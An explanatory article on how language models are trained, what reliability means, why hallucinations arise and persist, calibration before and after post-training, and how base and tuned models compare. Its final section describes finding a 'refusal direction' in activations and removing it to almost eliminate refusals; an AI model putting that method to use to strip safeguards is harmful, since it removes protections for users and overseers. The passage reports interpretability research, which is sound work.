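# Whether AI systems need extensive training to behave reliably, or can be made correct from the start

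## How language models are trained, and what counts as reliable

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or operate a computer for someone. Developers start with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and use an automatic procedure to adjust them to improve the outputs, rather than writing rules for the model's behaviour. Training begins with one very long stage on text from the web, scientific papers and code, followed by several shorter stages that turn the model into an assistant. Fully trained models still make mistakes, and often nobody can predict which tasks they will get wrong. These mistakes raise the question of whether reliable behaviour requires long training or whether a system could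 be correct from the start.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It minimises the model's average error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens the error, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident misses cost the most.

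Pretraining produces a base model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, illustrates its behavior with two requests. Given "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", a base model may well continue with "Paris", because that pattern is common in text. Asked for a data record with one exact field and no surrounding text, the same model may ignore one of the conditions, because pretraining doesn't specifically penalize this. It may also repeat the question or write both sides of a conversation. Raschka says that a model's capability comes mostly from pretraining and its policy for responding to users comes mostly from later training, though the stages overlap.

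Midtraining is the last part of pretraining. The model still trains to predict the next token, but on a smaller, better selection of data, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) falls.

Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on requests paired with good replies, raising the probability of each reply's tokens given the request. The training objective is usually still next-token prediction.

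Preference training raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

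Outcome RL trains a model to maximise the average score its own attempts receive from a checker that scores only the final answer. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average. Suppose three of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 3/8, so training makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 5/8, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 3/8. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

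### How much training is "extensive"

Most developers do not publish the details of this process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published all of them for one family of models, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. The table gives the figures for the family's larger reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Amount of data | Elapsed time |
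|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, then merged | about 1.5 days |
| Extension to long documents | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| SFT | about 2.25 million examples (45.2 billion tokens) | about 2 days |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 pairs of answers | several days |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 5 days |

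Training took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, with 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on post-training. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. SFT used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. The proportions are similar in SmolLM3, another openly documented model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives its token counts as 8 trillion for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for midtraining and long-document training, and 37.5 billion for post-training.

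Reinforcement learning takes more computing than the number of examples suggests, because the model has to write many attempts at each prompt. In Olmo 3, these attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and for the 32-billion-parameter model, generating them took about five times as much computing as learning from them. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to produce version 3.1. That extension alone used about 12% as much processor time as pretraining, and the team stopped for lack of computing power while scores were still rising.

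Olmo 3's preference training also relied less on human judgment than the name suggests. For the reasoning model, the team paired answers from a large model with answers from a tiny model of the same family and treated the large model's answers as better, assuming that they usually are.

Midtraining makes it harder to judge what a model can do before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in their midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens raised the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A base model like this has already been trained on much of the kind of material once reserved for post-training, so a strong result from it is weak evidence of what a model can learn from plain text.

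### What is known of spending on reinforcement learning

Little public information exists on how much leading developers spend on each stage of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth paid for the final runs behind released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. They found that the share for final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. A "final run" includes both pretraining and post-training, so the estimates don't show how much was spent on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which published the estimates, cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, but that figure isn't broken down either.

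Indirect evidence suggests that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training computation. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling up computing for reinforcement learning. In February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Meta and Google DeepMind, now did mostly reinforcement learning work. However, one supplier's mix of work is weak evidence of how any laboratory divides its computing. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, the coding software company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical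 Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the successor, with continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

Some of the money spent on training goes to reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces with a grading scheme. One example is a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric, written by consultants or designers, for what makes a good slide deck. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, some of it in this form, to Chinese laboratories alone. It also attributes all of the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, to post-training, because each pair shares a base model.

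On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes an Anthropic co-founder's clarification that this figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the very largest models may exceed it. By the usual rule of thumb, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, a hundredth of that figure.

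Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with an index of test results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a much lower index score, 137 against 149. Comparisons within one company are safer than comparisons across the two, because the companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Still, the Sonnet scores suggest that post-training contributes more than a finishing touch, though the index measures capability rather than reliability.

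### What reliability means

Engineers call a system reliable if it does its job dependably for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply that definition to AI and require any claim of reliability to include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence is no longer valid when the model, the instructions or the connected tools change. They count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. A system that recognises a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably by their standard.

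*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it runs the same task. If it succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

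A system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The testers measure this by rewording the instructions, making a tool time out or renaming the fields in a database, then dividing the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it.

Predictability is whether users can tell from a system's stated confidence when to trust it. Its best-known component is calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users pick out the good answers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that the system was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure.

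They define safety narrowly, as a limit on the damage when something goes wrong. To score it, they multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtract the product from 1. They exclude this score from their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. They don't cover deliberate attacks or the question of whether a system has acceptable values, which needs other tests.

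None of the four is the same as average accuracy. Across 15 models, the team found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The difference shows up in the two numbers developers quote most. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, so it describes a model at its best.

The same model can look excellent, poor or useless depending on which measure of success is reported. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, is about 94%, because all eight fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 5.8%. The chance that all eight are right is 0.3⁸, or about 0.0066%.

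Suppose a second model always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@1, its pass@8 and its rate of getting all eight attempts right are all 30%. The two models have the same average accuracy, but the second has less hidden potential, and anyone who learns which questions it can solve can rely on it completely for those. Even a high average doesn't guarantee consistency. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt gets all eight right only 43% of the time.

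Pass@k is more useful when someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can have a model make eight attempts and keep the one that passes, but a patient with a medical question gets one answer and has no similar way to check it.

Training recipes are not necessarily designed to raise the all-of-k figure either. In preparing the reinforcement learning data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped problems that the model already solved in more than 62.5% of attempts, to focus computing on the problems that taught the model the most. A problem solved in six of eight attempts was therefore dropped, although the model still got it wrong a quarter of the time.

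### Four meanings of "correct from the start"

The phrase can stand for at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Someone may mean that a base model is already reliable without post-training. Testing this requires running a base model and its post-trained descendant on the same tasks many times. Sebastian Raschka recommends taking both from one family and giving each its intended prompt format, since a model can do badly merely because the format is unfamiliar. The tester also needs to know what midtraining contained, for the reason Olmo 3 illustrates.

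A different proposal is to shape good behaviour from the start of pretraining by choosing or writing the text the model learns from. Such a system may need as much training as any other, but it would begin learning good behaviour earlier. A fair test needs two pretraining runs that differ only in the text being tested, followed by identical post-training and a comparison of the finished models. At the scale of Olmo 3, each run would occupy about a thousand processors for six weeks, which is a strong reason to experiment on smaller models.

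Software engineers use "correct by construction" in a stricter sense, for a program that has been proved to meet a specification before anyone uses it. Even good test scores cannot establish this. The proof covers only what the specification requires. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that loses half of the entries can still be proved correct. Nobody has such a specification for "give good advice".

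Finally, a designer can build in structure that leaves less to learn. A calculator adds correctly without any training examples, and earlier expert systems stored their reasoning as explicit rules that a person could inspect. A language model with a calculator attached still has to learn when to use it. Evidence for this approach therefore has to show how much less data a system with the structure needs to reach the same reliability, and whether the advantage holds on tasks the designer did not have in mind.

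## Theory: why models trained only on text make errors

A base model can be reliable without post-training only if learning to predict text is enough to produce correct answers. Mathematical work on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, shows that for some facts it isn't enough, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace the problem to the difference between predicting a sentence and asserting it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor is helpful on a phone keyboard when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but when it writes such sentences by itself, they look right and are almost all false.

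### Judging statements and making them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general bound by comparing the task of generating a valid text with that of recognising one. It splits a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training text is entirely valid, which favours the model.

In the recognition task, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier has to label each item as valid or not. Half of the items come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors drawn from E, with every error equally likely.

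Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
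- err_iiv is the fraction of Is-It-Valid items that the model, used as a classifier, labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for facts like birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that the classifier would label valid and the share of the training text that it would.

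The proof covers the classifier's two possible mistakes separately, and one of them is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, and the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. An accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier's other mistake is to reject valid text. Suppose it rejects 30% of the training text, which is 15% of the exam. If δ is zero, it must also reject 30% of the model's output. Valid texts can make up very little of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the 15% that this mistake adds to err_iiv.

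The bound is almost exact for one person whose birthday never appears in the training data. With no information about the date, the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the exam wrong, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The lower bound on err is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual chance of a wrong guess is 364/365, or 99.726%.

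All of this depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that after pretraining. They consider multiplying the model's probability for every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the pretraining loss changes with s at a rate whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

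### The birthday example

Calculating the bound requires knowing how many facts the training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the text itself. The fraction of examples that appear exactly once is close to the probability that the next example will be new. Kalai and Vempala first applied this estimate to hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and the answer "I don't know", which they count as valid.

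In their model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so no pattern in the data can reveal it. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample, and its 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty.

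The singleton rate is the percentage of examples in the training text whose fact appears only once. Suppose a text contains 100 statements of birthdays. Eighty are about the same ten celebrities, and the other twenty are about twenty people who each appear once. The singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. A model can memorise those twenty people's birthdays, so its errors need not be about them. A high singleton rate matters because it indicates that the text leaves out many other people's birthdays, which the model has to guess.

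For example, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The table shows the formula's result for sr = 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, before subtracting δ.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for an unlucky sample | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
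| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The bound falls below zero, and so guarantees nothing, when there are fewer than about 327,000 examples. It approaches 19.5% as the amount of data grows without limit. "At least 20%" is therefore a rounded figure that holds only when N, the number of birthday statements (not tokens), is very large. The 20% singleton rate is an illustrative figure, not a measured one.

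The lower bound is low for a million examples mostly because the proof makes a generous allowance for chance, so it does not show that a model with less data makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate of a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. This limit works out at 21.2% for a million examples and 20.1% for a hundred million.

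In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula's bound is uninformative for most country capitals. These appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

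### A model that never errs

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors by this definition. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. Suppose 90% of the training examples give a date and 10% say "I don't know". The model always gives a response that appears in only 10% of the examples, so δ is 0.9 and the lower bound on the error rate is far below zero.

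A more useful model would give the dates it had seen and say "I don't know" for everyone else. It would make no errors, but in the birthday example its miscalibration, δ, would be about 0.2, just enough to cancel the singleton rate.

Pretraining pushes a model away from this cautious behaviour, because predicting text well requires guessing even when the model has no information. For example, a document might give a person's birthday that the model has never seen. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 on that date. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5, and one that puts everything on "I don't know" has an infinite loss.

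Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve this, since the theorem already allows for them. A model learns from such text how often writers say they don't know something, but that frequency has little to do with which facts are missing from the model's own training data.

The theorem therefore rules out making a system correct from the start by pretraining it on flawless text alone, but it leaves open training goals that penalize false statements more than admissions of ignorance. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models trained to be good predictors may need post-training to reduce this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues go further and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

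That system is also nearly useless outside its fixed list, and in general, avoiding errors by saying less makes a system less useful. A separate line of theory studies learners that must produce new, valid sentences of an unknown language. According to *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026), the central tension in this theory is that learners with broad coverage of the language often produce invalid sentences.

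### Errors that a better model can avoid

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Kalai and Vempala stress that statistics do not force a model to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in its training data, or about systematic matters like arithmetic. Language models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. The singleton argument does not explain this, because most publications appear in several places, such as an author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way of storing titles than a database.

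They call this a poor-model error. An extreme case is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two are equally likely and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

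Counting letters is a more recent example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in steps, spells the word out and gets the right answer, 1. A better design or a different way of working can remove errors of this kind, but no design can supply a birthday that is missing from the training text.

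### Why errors survive post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero.

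"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, covering science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, an answer that admits uncertainty may count as unhelpful and get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

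Outcome RL can apply the same rule during training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question whose answer it cannot find, and one guess is right by luck. Under the group-average method, training makes that guess more likely, with a weight of 7/8. An attempt that said "I don't know" scores zero, so training makes it less likely, just as it does for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a model's confidence in its answer is 60%, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence is above 75%.

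The *Nature* version tests how the choice of scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced errors for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. But it also reduced their accuracy, the figure developers usually advertise, by 3 to 13 points. When the questions included a rule that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right one gained, the safeguard raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points.

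In the same experiment, all four post-trained models scored below zero without the safeguard when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that grading is why hallucinations persist, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare two otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. Their explanation also assumes that developers select models largely by these scores, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

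### Calibration before and after post-training

The error bounds need calibration at only one threshold. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether base models are also calibrated about the meaning of their answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens but give the same answer when the question is about the capital of France. The team therefore drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. A calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

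Pretraining does not explicitly require a model's confidence to match its accuracy, but researchers have an explanation of why the two should match anyway. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the part of the loss that depends on which answer it gives, from 0.696 to 0.673 on average. Training that minimises the loss should make such an easy improvement.

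A language model writes one token at a time, which complicates this. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, and it can do that only if it already has some estimate of how likely it is to give each answer.

The team fully proved one of the explanation's three steps, that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of the kind just described would lower its loss. They have only partial proofs that pretrained models make every such adjustment that is easy to learn, and that such an adjustment is easy to learn when the model can estimate its own answers in advance. They therefore call the whole mechanism a conjecture. It predicts that base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models that have been through preference training or reinforcement learning need not be, and neither need models that reason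 step by step, because they cannot tell at the start what their final answer will be.

The team ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets covered mathematics and the other two general knowledge. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and some models with under a billion parameters were as well calibrated as much larger ones. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

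Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To see which stage caused this, the team compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. That fits the theory, since SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not. The comparison covers only one family of models, so it doesn't establish that every form of preference training has this effect. There are also several training methods for restoring calibration afterwards.

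A small calculation suggests why training for reward would worsen calibration. Suppose a calibrated base model has 70% confidence in its most common answer to each of a set of questions. It gives that answer 70% of the time, and the answer is right for 70% of the questions. If the model answers each question once, it is therefore right at least 49% of the time, and at most 58% even if its second most common answer is always right when the first is wrong. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right 70% of the time. Rewarding right answers favours this second model, which is more accurate and perfectly consistent. But all 50 of its answers to a question would agree, so the team's method would measure its confidence as 100%. Losing calibration can thus be a side effect of becoming more reliable in other ways.

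Step-by-step reasoning also made even base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, but there it made them underconfident. On a set of school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although it often came up in only a modest share of the 50 attempts. Post-trained models that reasoned in steps were underconfident on these problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

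To test the mechanism more directly, the team also trained a small add-on to five Qwen base models to predict, straight from the question, the mix of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted the mix well, the model was well calibrated. The add-on did worst when the model used step-by-step reasoning, as the theory would suggest.

Good calibration in a base model is of limited use to someone who asks a question once, because a single answer does not show that 15 of 50 attempts would have given a different answer. The tests also did not cover confidence that a model states in words. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that rewording a question without changing its meaning can produce a very different mix of answers. Asking a question in six different wordings gave a better guide to which answers were right than repeating one wording six times.

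There is little public information on whether the most capable systems are calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the developers' reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did, and it showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward.

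### From facts to conduct

These results concern what a model states, and the mathematics behind them explains little about how it behaves. The error bound assumes that the training text is entirely valid. Factual mistakes in the text would be expected to raise the base model's error rate further. But assuming valid text leaves out the main difficulty with conduct, which is that ordinary text is full of people who lie, cheat and lose their tempers, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them accurately. If a tenth of the speakers in some situation lie, a perfectly calibrated model will produce a lie in that situation a tenth of the time.

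The framework also gives every error the same weight, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong birthday counts the same as an instruction that deletes a company's records. The framework classifies each response using only the request and the reply, but the right action often depends on what the user meant or on what happened earlier in a long task.

Conduct also has no equivalent of the singleton rate. One can count how often a text mentions a birthday, but not how often it settles what an assistant should do in a situation that no one has written about. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they guess at unseen birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern. The theorems don't establish whether honesty or restraint is more like spelling or more like birthdays.

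## Comparing models with and without post-training

The simplest way to find out what post-training contributes is to give the same requests to a base model and its post-trained version. A fair comparison is hard because a base model has learned to continue documents, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always its answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model. The prompt was a short program with the question "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?" GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, and did not pick one, much as an exam paper might. In about half of its attempts, though, GPT-3 did answer. Someone who tried only once and got the four options would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't answer the question.

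The same researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through SFT on about 13,000 prompts followed by RLHF. For the largest model, SFT used 0.13% as much computing as pretraining, and the reinforcement learning used 1.6%. Paid labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt also included worked examples, which make an answer the natural way to continue the text. The better prompt removed two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead over a 50% split, and post-training accounted for the rest.

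InstructGPT also made up information less often on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. It did so in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories. And because post-training had made it better at following instructions, including bad ones, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt called for toxic text.

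### Benchmark scores and the choice of prompt

Later comparisons usually help the base model by putting a few solved examples before each question. A prompt with such examples is "few-shot", and one without them is "zero-shot".

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) trained 90 models on instructions and compared them with their base models. Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-2 13B, their main test case, scored close to chance. With examples, its performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of the tuned models. They looked for a correlation rather than equal scores because the tuned models had trained on far more examples than fit in a prompt. They conclude that the pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do. Their result supports the view that instruction tuning mostly makes existing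 abilities easier to use, but two models can score worst on the same tasks without being equally reliable.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) found that many tuned models did far worse than their own base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the prompt contained no examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the base and tuned models in five of the pairs.

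| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

These are pass@20 scores, meaning a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base models started each attempt with a different first token and continued with the most probable text, which produces varied solutions. The tuned models drew 20 samples at a setting so close to deterministic that most were probably near-copies of one another. Varied attempts raise pass@20 much more than near-copies do. If attempts are independent, an 11% chance of being right on each is enough for a score of 90%, so the base models' high scores are compatible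 with poor reliability on any one attempt.

The answer format also differed. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured data record, while base models wrote freely and a small helper model extracted the first final answer. Something other than mathematical skill seems to have affected the zero-shot scores in the table, because the tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters beat the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion, by 17 points.

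Munjal and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that tuned models depend on examples in the prompt. If so, that is a weakness, since a robust model should not lose 30 points when the examples are missing. But the researchers did not test the tuned models with the base models' sampling method, so the experiment can't separate the effects of post-training from those of sampling and format.

They also warn about automatic grading. On Math-500, a harder test whose answers use typeset notation, they graded the same outputs with two standard programs. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under one program, but only 0.8 points higher under the other. For Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the program. Checking some answers by hand, the researchers found that one program marked a correct "1/4" wrong because the model used a different typesetting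 command for the fraction. Both programs marked "C" wrong where the answer key had "(C)". Post-training changes how a model formats its answers, so a grader that is sensitive to format can make two equally good models score differently or hide a real difference between them.

The base models also scored higher in six of eight pairs on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, when the prompt had no examples. However, the published scores for two unrelated base models, SmolLM3 and a small Llama 3, are identical in six of the seven categories. This looks like a copying error, so the results for those two pairs are doubtful.

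### Base models that refuse harmful requests

Some base models refuse harmful requests without post-training. On 100 harmful instructions from the public test set JailbreakBench, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it may have missed refusals worded differently.

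Post-training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that two of the base models, Qwen and Gemma, already had. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma, even when the direction came from the chat version. In LLaMA 1, removing it made little difference to the base model's refusals.

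The base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining text may contain its refusals. Alibaba has also disclosed that it mixes instruction data into the pretraining data for its Qwen models. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web text predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long explanations from its chat version, and some of its other outputs only repeated the request.

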